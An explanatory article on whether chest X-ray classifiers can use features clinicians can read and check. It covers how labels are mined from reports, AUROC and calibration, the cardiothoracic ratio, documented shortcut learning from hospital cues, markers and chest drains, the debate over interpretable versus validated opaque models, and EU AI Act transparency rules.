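# Readable and Predictive Features in Medical Image Classifiers: The Case of Chest X-rays

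## What a chest X-ray classifier does and what makes a feature readable

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a digital X-ray of the chest and estimates, for each condition on a fixed list, the probability that the patient has it. Almost all such programs are now neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's millions of weights until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of images. The network computes intermediate quantities, called features, which in an ordinary network have no names. Some researchers want features that a clinician can read and that the network's predictions also depend on.

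On a frontal chest X-ray, the lungs look dark because they are full of air, while bone, muscle and fluid look pale. The heart is the pale shape between the lungs, the ribs cross both lungs, and the diaphragm lies below them. The chest X-ray is the most common medical imaging study in the world, according to *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). Doctors use it to look for heart and lung disease and to check that tubes and pacemakers are in the right place.

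A finding is something a radiologist can point to on the image, such as a pale patch in the lung (an opacity), a wide heart or fluid at the lung base. A diagnosis is a claim about the patient, and it usually requires more than the image. When air spaces in the lung fill up, the cause may be infection, edema or bleeding, and radiologists rely on the patient's history to tell these apart, according to the radiologist who settled disputed labels for *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026). Similarly, a large heart is not necessarily a failing one, as Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać (2021) stress in *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*. The lists of labels that classifiers predict mix findings and diagnoses. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) at Stanford included pneumonia in the labels for *CheXpert*, one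 of the main datasets, "despite being a clinical diagnosis".

### Where the labels come from

Three public collections supply most of the training images:

- ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients, with labels for fourteen conditions.
- CheXpert holds 224,316 images of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital.
- MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images of 65,379 patients who came through the emergency department of a Boston hospital, together with the radiologists' written reports.

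A program extracts nearly all of these labels from reports that radiologists wrote during routine care. The CheXpert labeler first searches the report's summary, the "Impression", for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then applies grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative ("no evidence of") or uncertain ("may represent"). Finally, it merges the mentions into one label per condition, leaving the label blank if the report never mentions the condition. Researchers usually treat a blank as negative.

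Some errors arise because the program misreads the report. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the first version of the NIH dataset, compared its labeler with human annotations of 2,435 reports from another collection. About a third of the labeler's pneumonia labels were wrong (precision 0.66), and it missed six in ten masses (recall 0.40), but the test included only 40 reports with pneumonia and 15 with a mass.

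A better text reader would not remove the larger errors, because reports don't describe everything on the image. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of expert labels for 500 CheXpert studies. One set was the majority vote of five radiologists who saw only the images, and the other came from a radiologist who saw only the report summaries. Of the 151 hearts labeled enlarged from the images, 101 were labeled negative from the reports. In intensive care, where patients get repeated X-rays, radiologists often don't mention a large heart unless it has changed. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) similarly found, in 1,000 studies, that most of the gap between image and report labels came from findings that called for no action. Reports can also include findings that radiologists would not label from the image alone. A radiologist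 who saw last week's film may report an effusion (fluid around the lung) as "decreased" when too little fluid remains for someone who sees only today's film to identify it.

Fytas and colleagues repeated the comparison on 650 studies from Cambridge, with twelve conditions. Of the findings that were positive on the image, 59% were negative in the report; of those positive in the report, 40% were negative on the image. The image readers also disagreed with each other. Two radiologists reading images reached a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of only 0.15 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and 0.67 for effusion. When the same two read reports, they reached 0.80 to 0.94. Report labels are therefore reproducible but partly reflect something other than the image, and image labels are noisy. The choice of labels affects how models compare. Within one family of fine-tuned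 models, the rankings for atelectasis under image labels and report labels were only weakly correlated (rank correlation about 0.21). Image labels are the more natural reference for readable features, because a clinician is meant to be able to check these features by looking at the image.

### From pixels to a probability

One example is ResNet-50, a standard network that Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2019) trained on ChestX-ray14 in *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*. The original film, some 2,000 by 3,000 pixels, is shrunk to 224 by 224, or about 50,000 gray values, before it enters the network. The first layer slides 64 small filters over the image and records how strongly each one responds at each position. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, with more filters and coarser grids, until a 7 by 7 grid remains with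 2,048 values in each cell. Averaging over the grid gives a list of 2,048 numbers, $v$, which is the network's internal code for the image.

The last layer turns the code into one probability per condition $k$:

$$p_k = \sigma(w_k \cdot v + b_k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For each condition $k$, the final layer multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b_k$, and converts the sum to an output $p_k$ between 0 and 1. Each condition has its own sum, so a patient can score high on several. During training, the penalty is $-\log p_k$ if the condition is labeled present and $-\log(1-p_k)$ if it is labeled absent. For a condition labeled present, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. Training adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the average penalty.

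The final step is a weighted sum, a kind of model statisticians have long regarded as transparent. But the 1,307th entry of $v$ has no name, so knowing its weight helps nobody. After building models for social workers, surgeons and security analysts, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that "ML models are only as interpretable as their features".

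### How to score a classifier

Accuracy, the share of images a classifier gets right, is a poor measure of a classifier when the disease is rare. ChestX-ray14 has pneumonia labels on 1.28% of its images, or 128 in every 10,000. On 10,000 such images, a program that always answers "no" would be right 9,872 times, an accuracy of 98.7%. A second program that catches 100 of the 128 cases but raises 500 false alarms would make 528 mistakes. Its accuracy would be lower, at 94.7%, even though it finds most of the cases and the first program finds none.

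The same problem affects claims about the labels. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for NIH Chest X-ray dataset* repeats the expectation that the text-mined labels are more than 90% accurate. A labeler that never assigned the pneumonia label would also be more than 90% accurate for pneumonia, because pneumonia is rare in the dataset.

Researchers therefore mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting half. The program that always says "no" gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. The second program gets 0.87. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 of Baltruschat and colleagues reached 0.89 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and 0.74 for pneumonia. The difference between a finding and a diagnosis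 doesn't seem to explain this gap, because infiltration is a finding, like cardiomegaly, and scored even lower than pneumonia, at 0.70.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every output by ten leaves it unchanged but makes the probabilities wrong. A calibrated classifier gives probabilities that match how often the condition occurs, so one in five of the images it scores at 0.2 has the condition. Calibration depends on the base rate, the share of patients who have the condition, and base rates differ a great deal between collections. Cardiomegaly is labelled on 2.5% of the images in ChestX-ray14. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* reports training counts that correspond to 12.3% for CheXpert and 19.7% for MIMIC-CXR. A classifier can therefore rank images as well at a new hospital as at the old one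 and still give badly wrong probabilities.

### Readable, predictive and medically relevant

A feature is readable if a clinician can name it, see it in the image and check its value. It is predictive if its value carries information about the diagnosis. Zytek and colleagues make a similar distinction for tabular data, but their definition of "readable" requires only that users understand the words. In their example of predicting a car's top speed, the car's color is readable but doesn't help the prediction, and an engineered variable named x12 is predictive but users can't tell what it means. For images, it makes sense to require more than a familiar name, because a reported heart width of 15 cm is of little use to a doctor who can't measure it on the film and get the same result.

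Being readable does not make a feature predictive, or vice versa. Heart width has both properties, since anyone can measure it and it predicts cardiomegaly. The total number of ribs is also readable, but it predicts almost nothing because nearly everyone has twelve pairs. (The number of ribs *visible* above the diaphragm is a separate feature, discussed below.) A texture statistic, such as the average difference in brightness between neighboring pixels across the lung, may well track fine scarring, but no radiologist could confirm a value of 0.37 by looking at the film.

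X-ray equipment often burns text into the corner of the image, such as the patient's orientation or the time. Johnson and colleagues removed names and dates from MIMIC-CXR, and reviewers who checked 6,900 of the images by eye found remaining text such as "MICU", which stands for medical intensive care unit. Those letters are easy to read, and they would also predict several diseases in that hospital because patients in intensive care are very ill. But they have nothing to do with the lungs, and they would predict nothing in a hospital that prints a different code or none. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

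The circumstances of an X-ray carry information even when the image has no lettering. Baltruschat and colleagues gave a small network only the patient's age and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, without the image, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.61. Age is related to disease, but the beam direction mostly reflects whether the patient could stand up.

The two requirements need a third, medical relevance. The feature must be linked to the disease through anatomy or physiology, which is also the best reason to expect the association to hold at other hospitals. Zytek and colleagues have a similar category, "meaningful" features, which users have reason to believe are related to the outcome. But their test depends on the user's judgment, and clinicians can be mistaken about what matters.

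### Heart size and lung size as measurements

The standard measure of heart size on an X-ray is the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. A heart 15 cm wide in a chest 28 cm wide has a ratio of 15/28, or 0.54. Truszkiewicz and colleagues give 0.42 to 0.50 as the normal range, and by the usual threshold of 0.5 this heart is enlarged.

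The ratio is close to ideal as a readable feature, but how well it predicts depends on the target. It predicts the *label* cardiomegaly well, because radiologists use that word for a ratio above 0.5, but it predicts the actual size of the heart less well. *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs* (Simkus, Gutierrez Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) compared the ratio with magnetic resonance scans of 309 patients. Two radiologists measuring the same films agreed almost perfectly, but the AUROC for true enlargement was only 0.6 to 0.7. A cut-off of 0.51 caught 53% of enlarged left ventricles and wrongly flagged 22% of normal ones. The heart is probably large if the ratio is above 0.55 and probably isn't if it is below 0.45. Simkus and colleagues advise against basing clinical decisions on values in between, such as 0.54.

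The ratio also changes with the patient's breathing. Tomita, Yamashiro and colleagues (2015), in *Changes in Cross-Sectional Area and Transverse Diameter of the Heart*, scanned 43 patients by computed tomography (CT) as they breathed in and out. Breathing out narrowed the chest from 26.2 to 25.0 cm and widened the heart from 11.6 to 12.1 cm, because the rising diaphragm tips the heart onto its side. The average ratio rose from 0.44 to 0.49. If the patient with the 15 cm heart had breathed out before the exposure, the same proportions would give a heart of roughly 14.4 cm in a chest of 29.3 cm on a full breath. The ratio would then be 0.49, and the heart would no longer count as enlarged. A good breath shows at least ten posterior ribs through the lung, according to *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease*, so counting the visible ribs helps a reader judge whether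 to trust the ratio, even though the count reveals little about disease.

The patient's position also affects the ratio. In the preferred view, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters from behind (posteroanterior, or PA). Patients too ill to stand get a portable X-ray in bed, with the beam entering from the front (anteroposterior, or AP). The heart lies toward the front of the chest, so in the AP view it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Truszkiewicz and colleagues cite a proposal to raise the threshold to 0.55 for AP films, which would make a ratio of 0.54 normal. AP films are common and make up 40% of ChestX-ray14. *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction*, a study of deaths in intensive care, computed the ratio from portable films and used it only as an input variable because of the magnification.

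Lung size can also indicate other diseases, since scarring (fibrosis) shrinks the lungs and emphysema, which traps air, inflates them. In *Automated estimation of total lung volume using chest radiographs and deep learning*, Sogancioglu, Murphy and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate lung volume from a frontal and a side view. The estimates differed from the breathing-test value by 8.1% on average, but for individual patients the error could reach about a liter either way. Differences in breath and posture again seem to cause much of the error. On artificial X-rays computed from a CT scan, which have the same breath and posture as the scan, the error against the scan's volume was 2.9%. On real X-rays taken within two weeks of the scan, it was 15.7%.

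A shallow breath makes the lungs look small and the heart look wide, so when a model uses both measures, one won't reliably correct the other.

### Built-in features and post-hoc explanations

There are two ways to explain a prediction to a clinician. One is a post-hoc explanation, which applies a second method to a finished network. Baltruschat and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which works out how strongly each part of the last grid influenced the output and colors the image accordingly. Grad-CAM requires no change to the network and does not reduce its accuracy. But a highlighted patch over the heart doesn't show which feature the network used. It may have responded to the width of the heart, to a pacemaker, or to fluid in the sac around the heart. The resolution is also coarse. Each cell in a 7 by 7 grid covers several centimeters of the patient, while cardiothoracic ratios of 0.50 and 0.54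 differ by only one centimeter of heart width.

The other way is to build the model so that the prediction goes through the readable feature. In a toy version, a network measures the cardiothoracic ratio $r$ and the model outputs $p = \sigma(40(r - 0.52))$, which is 0.69 for $r = 0.54$. A radiologist who measures the heart again and finds 14 cm rather than 15 can enter $r = 0.50$, and the output drops to 0.31. Concept bottleneck models do the same with a list of named findings. The explanation is faithful from $r$ onward because it is the calculation itself. An ordinary network with 2,048 unnamed numbers inside still computes $r$ from the pixels, and somebody has to check its measurements against the film.

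## Why clinicians ask for readable features

A clinician might want to read a model's features to catch a model that relies on the wrong cue, to decide when to overrule it on a particular patient, to answer for the decision afterwards, or to learn something about the disease. Nearly all the experiments concern the first of these reasons.

### Catching a model that uses the wrong cue

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a standard network on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on 3,807 images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

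Much of the first figure had little to do with lungs. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the pool but only 20% of the others. A rule that ranks images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above the NIH, would therefore rank 91% of the pneumonia images high and 80% of the others low. Because the rule gives only two scores, its AUROC is the average of those two shares, (0.91 + 0.80)/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this rule on their test set and got 0.861. The rule cannot distinguish patients within a single hospital, and there the pooled network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

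The network could tell the hospitals apart. A second network, trained only to name the hospital, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the film to show left or right, but the marker wasn't necessary. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at one hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the films.

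To test whether the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The last figure is rough because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images (the 95% interval runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the design leaves little doubt that the network used the hospital.

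Many early COVID-19 classifiers were a more extreme case. They took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two classes perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a model using 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific papers, and negative images from the NIH collection. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

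Heat maps of the model's decisions often highlighted the left/right markers and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' influence by swapping them between a positive and a negative film. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative film's score as much, and none lowered the positive film's score as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative film up into the top corners multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These results come from single films, so the effect sizes may not be typical. The models also picked up some real signs of disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these explained only a minority of the performance.

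Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast that could reveal the COVID-19 label. It found them in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

In both of these cases somebody eventually found the cue. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, describe a case where nobody has. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believed X-rays didn't show. On chest X-rays from hospitals the networks had never seen, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and from a combination of age, sex, disease and build at most 0.65. The networks still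 worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays, and they usually did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. The team could not isolate any feature responsible.

The result may not extend to every kind of image. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also notes that a network can contain information without using it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that disease classifiers do use demographic information. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, they trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR. The more accurately a model's features predicted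 a patient's age, sex or race, the more its rate of missed disease tended to differ between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the combinations they highlight. This correlation across models doesn't show what any one model did with any one patient.

### Shortcuts in current models

Newer classifiers often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, often with the radiologists' reports. Shortcuts persist in these classifiers, even though size and variety might have been expected to make the peculiarities of individual hospitals matter less.

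Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built an image editor that adds a chosen finding to a real X-ray while leaving most of the image unchanged. They added one finding at a time to X-rays that had none and recorded how four existing models changed their scores for the other conditions. A good model should raise the score for the added finding and perhaps for conditions that commonly accompany it, but all four also raised other scores. The foundation model Ark+ was the least affected, yet adding a lung mass still raised its score for every other condition, including hernia, by 20 to 58 percentile points.

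When used to add some other finding, the image editor also enlarged the heart in at least a third of cases. That could explain a higher score for cardiomegaly or fluid in the lungs, but probably not for hernia. When Cooke and colleagues added edited images to a model's training data, most of the unwanted reactions disappeared, but the model then tended instead to underrate one condition when another was present.

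Chest drains are the classic shortcut for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it, because a drain is the treatment. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that an older network trained on the NIH images had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without, a result cited in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026). Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and reports. However, a program supplied the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and it missed a visible drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected. Such errors put images with drains in the group without them, which could hide a larger gap.

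*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on chest X-rays with the lungs covered by a black box. These networks still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of at least 0.74, while the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view gave only 0.60. Networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. Some of the remaining signal is legitimate, since the heart and part of any fluid around the lungs lie outside the mask, and the size of the box reveals the size of the lungs. But an AUROC of 0.74 without the lungs is hard to justify, because pneumonia is a disease of the lung itself.

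### Overruling the model, answering for it and learning from it

AUROC measures how well a classifier performs across many patients, but a doctor has to judge its output for one. Suppose a model classifies a heart as enlarged because the cardiothoracic ratio is 0.54, but the radiologist counts only eight ribs above the diaphragm. That suggests the patient took a shallow breath, which can make the heart look wider, so the radiologist has a specific reason to discount the output. If the model had used 2,048 unnamed numbers instead, the radiologist would have to accept or reject the output without being able to check the reasons for it.

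Besides readable features, a well-calibrated probability would help a doctor judge when to be careful, since an output of 0.55 warrants a second look and one of 0.99 does not. But calibration often gets worse when a model is used at a new hospital. A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1, and when Zech and colleagues moved models between hospitals, the slopes ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. Pedersen and colleagues found the MedCLIP classifiers overconfident too. A probability also doesn't show whether it already reflects something the doctor knows. A doctor who hears that the patient has had a fever for three days should raise the estimate for pneumonia. But if the model's output already reflects that the film comes from a ward full of pneumonia patients, a doctor who also adjusts for the ward counts the same evidence twice.

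The third reason is that doctors have to justify their decisions to patients, to colleagues and sometimes in court. If a doctor says that the heart is more than half as wide as the chest on a full breath, a colleague can measure the X-ray and dispute it, but has no similar way to check a program's score of 0.83. Good trial results can show that it was reasonable to use the program, even without readable features, but they can't settle the separate question of whether the program was right about a particular patient.

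The last reason is that readable features could reveal new signs of disease. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to predict knee pain from knee X-rays. The standard severity grade that radiologists assign accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, and the network's score accounted for 43%. So the images contain signs of painful disease that the standard grade misses. A surgeon would like to know what those signs are, but the score alone doesn't identify them. This reason conflicts with the others, because a model can't discover new features if it is limited to those clinicians already know; it has to learn features before anyone names them.

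### What clinicians say they want

Surveys support some of this, although the ones about explanations are small and mostly outside radiology. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine for *What Clinicians Want*. The clinicians wanted to see which patient variables lay behind a prediction so they could compare it with their own judgment. They also saw explanations as a way to justify decisions to patients and colleagues, the third reason above.

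*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) studied 21 pathologists who worked with a model for grading prostate cancer. Besides the model's reasoning on individual cases, they wanted to know up front what it was good and bad at, how strict it was, and what its developers had designed it to do. Much of this up-front information comes from validation.

Radiologists have mostly answered broader questions about AI. In *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists and radiology residents*, Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues (2021) found that about three quarters of respondents expected AI to serve as a second reader. Their most common worry about adoption was ethical and legal issues, followed by a lack of knowledge. We might infer from these answers that a second reader would be awkward to disagree with if nobody could inspect its reasons, but not that radiologists demand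 readable features.

### Readable by design, or opaque and validated

Clinicians' preference for readable features does not by itself justify giving them readable models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) made the best-known argument for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues first that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because an explanation that matched it everywhere could replace it. She also argues that giving up the black box usually sacrifices little performance. Many problems have a large number of different models that perform about equally well, and a readable one is likely to be among them. She concludes that a high-stakes decision should not rest on a black box when a readable model performs as well.

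The first premise seems right, but an explanation can be unfaithful in places and still be useful. The heat maps made by DeGrave and colleagues led them to suspect the markers, and the swap experiment confirmed the suspicion. The second premise matters most for X-rays. Its best support comes from tables of data whose columns already have names, such as age or number of prior arrests. For an X-ray, somebody has to construct the named columns first. Rudin grants that images are harder and points to networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. Zech and colleagues were more pessimistic, writing that the transparency medical guidelines call for in prediction models, with every feature identified and every coefficient reported, is "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning". Researchers can measure how much accuracy readable models lose.

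Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept much of Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Because a heat map doesn't show which features the model used, doctors assume it used the ones they would have looked for themselves, and can be reassured even when the model is wrong. Current explanations therefore can't justify individual decisions, although they may help developers find faults. Ghassemi and her colleagues would instead protect patients through thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital where the model was developed.

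The argument about the gap is strong against heat maps but weaker against readable features such as the cardiothoracic ratio, which a doctor can measure again. A vaguer feature such as "opacity, 0.7" falls in between, because a doctor who expects an opacity may well see one.

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends the use of opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also often misled doctors. London concludes that doctors should ask for evidence that a tool is reliable at a defined task, and that an explanation cannot replace that evidence.

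Doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, but the comparison with drugs supports a higher standard of proof than most classifiers meet. A classifier's input changes with the scanner, whereas a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital. More importantly, a drug trial assigns the treatment at random, which breaks the link between the drug and how ill the patient was beforehand. Testing a classifier on stored X-rays leaves all such links in place, and shortcuts depend on them. The equivalent evidence for a classifier is a prospective trial, which is much stronger than an AUROC from a second hospital's archive.

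### Which failures each safeguard would have caught

Testing at another hospital catches shortcuts that differ between hospitals, as it did with the pooled pneumonia model, but the test has to be large enough. The model trained on Mount Sinai data alone scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.756 in Indiana, and with 39 cases Zech and colleagues couldn't distinguish that drop from chance. Scoring the pooled model separately at each training hospital would have revealed the same problem without new data.

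Readable names alone would not have exposed this failure. Consolidation, meaning lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, is a readable feature, but 59.7% of the Mount Sinai images had that label, compared with 4.2% of the NIH images. A network that learns "consolidation" from the pooled images can therefore use the hospital as a cue, as the original network did for pneumonia. A doctor would discover the shortcut only by looking at a film with clear lungs on which the model had reported consolidation. A measured distance, such as the width of the heart, is safer because the model has to mark two edges on the film.

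The COVID-19 models would also have failed an external test, but not completely. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in patient positioning in both of their collections, and found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. Some of the performance that remained in an external test may therefore still have come from shortcuts. A model that had to predict COVID-19 from a list of lung findings would have no entry for a left/right marker, so the marker could influence the output only by distorting one of the findings.

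The chest drain is the clearest case for readable features. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that detects drains can pass an external test at any number of hospitals. As Zech and colleagues pointed out, it may miss a collapsed lung in the emergency department, where the patient doesn't have a drain yet. Scoring patients without drains separately reveals the problem, but only if somebody already suspects drains. If the model's features were readable, "chest drain" would appear with a large weight, and any radiologist would object. A table of weights would also show that a lung mass raises the score for hernia. That association holds up in testing because very ill patients tend to have several findings at once in any hospital.

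Neither safeguard deals well with race. The networks of Gichoya and colleagues recognized it just as easily at new hospitals, so a model that relied on it could keep a good overall AUROC. Nobody knows which feature is responsible, so nobody can put it on a list or strike it off. Counting missed diagnoses separately for each group does reveal the harm, and it requires no explanation of the model. Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner recommended such audits in the race study, which they co-wrote. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a count for CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their reports. CheXzero was about as accurate as radiologists overall, but its gaps between groups in missed disease were larger than the radiologists' gaps.

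However, auditing a model's fairness at one hospital is not enough. In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues compared their models' fairness at the original hospital and elsewhere for 16 combinations of condition and patient attribute. In five of these combinations, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere.

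## What regulators require

People who argue for readable models often add that regulators already demand "explainable" AI. Whether they do depends on what the word means. In the rules, it and its relatives "transparency" and "interpretability" cover three different things. Take a classifier that gives a patient a score of 0.83 for cardiomegaly:

- **Documentation** describes how the company built and tested the model, such as the source of the training images, the design of the network and its AUROC at each test hospital.
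- **Information for users** helps a doctor interpret the 0.83. The doctor might learn that it is an estimated probability, that the program raises a flag above 0.5, and that accuracy drops on portable films.
- **Readable features** would give the doctor the heart width and chest width from which the model calculated the 0.83.

A company can supply documentation and information for users even if nobody can say what any of the network's 2,048 internal numbers represents. It would have to build a different kind of model only if regulators required readable features.

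### When the EU's AI Act reaches a classifier

In Europe the claim usually rests on three provisions of the AI Act, *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*, which the European Commission publishes in their amended form. Articles 13 and 14 apply to "high-risk" systems. AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organization that checks products before sale. According to MDCG (2025), the coordination group of national device regulators, this covers every device in class IIa or above. EU device law puts software that informs a diagnosis in at least class IIa, so a commercial chest X-ray classifier is high-risk. A classifier that a hospital builds under the exemption for in-house devices is not high-risk, because no notified body assesses it.

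The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027.

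The Omnibus also keeps medical devices under these rules for now. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as their own law. For products under Section B, hardly any of the Act applies directly, and the EU writes AI requirements into the product law instead. The Omnibus moves only machinery from Section A to Section B, and one of its recitals names the medical device regulations as Section A laws. The industry association MedTech Europe, in *AI Act deal lands* (2026), conceded that it had lobbied for a device-only route and failed. A separate Commission proposal, which LexisNexis described in *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), would move medical devices to Section B.

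Even without that move, the requirements could be weaker in practice than they look. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of them can be limited for products already covered by a law that protects people equally well, and Articles 13 and 14 are among the candidates. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a classifier before August 2028 can also keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. These may include many that public hospitals use, though the Omnibus does not mention hospitals.

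### Information for users and human oversight

Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The deployer here is the hospital. The system must come with instructions that cover, among other things:

- its intended purpose
- its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it
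- foreseeable risks to health
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients and the kind of input it needs

The part about circumstances could help somewhat against shortcuts. If a company knows that its pneumothorax detector does worse on patients without a chest drain, it has to say so in the instructions. A company that never tested the detector separately on those patients might have nothing to disclose, although a regulator could argue that the problem was foreseeable because researchers have described it for years.

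The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The natural reading is that a company must describe an explanation tool if the product has one but doesn't have to build one, since the qualifier would be pointless if every high-risk system had to explain its outputs.

Article 13 can be read more strictly, because its first paragraph covers the system's design as well as its paperwork. *Recital 72*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for designs that let deployers understand how the system works, not just interpret its output. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own. The MDCG document goes furthest, calling transparency and explainability "binding obligations" for high-risk medical AI and telling manufacturers to make sure deployers can understand the AI's "logic,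 limitations, and behaviour". The Finnish medicines agency, Fimea, also expects information on a system's operating logic.

This is probably the best support for the common claim, but it's weaker than it sounds. The MDCG document is a list of answers to manufacturers' questions, and it states that its views are not legally binding. It also doesn't define "logic". A company could explain that its network, trained on 200,000 labeled films, computes a weighted sum of learned image features. That would describe the logic of every classifier of this type, but it wouldn't help a radiologist with any one film. A list of measurements would be a much better explanation, but nothing in the document rules out the first one.

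Technical standards could eventually settle how much transparency is "sufficient". A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

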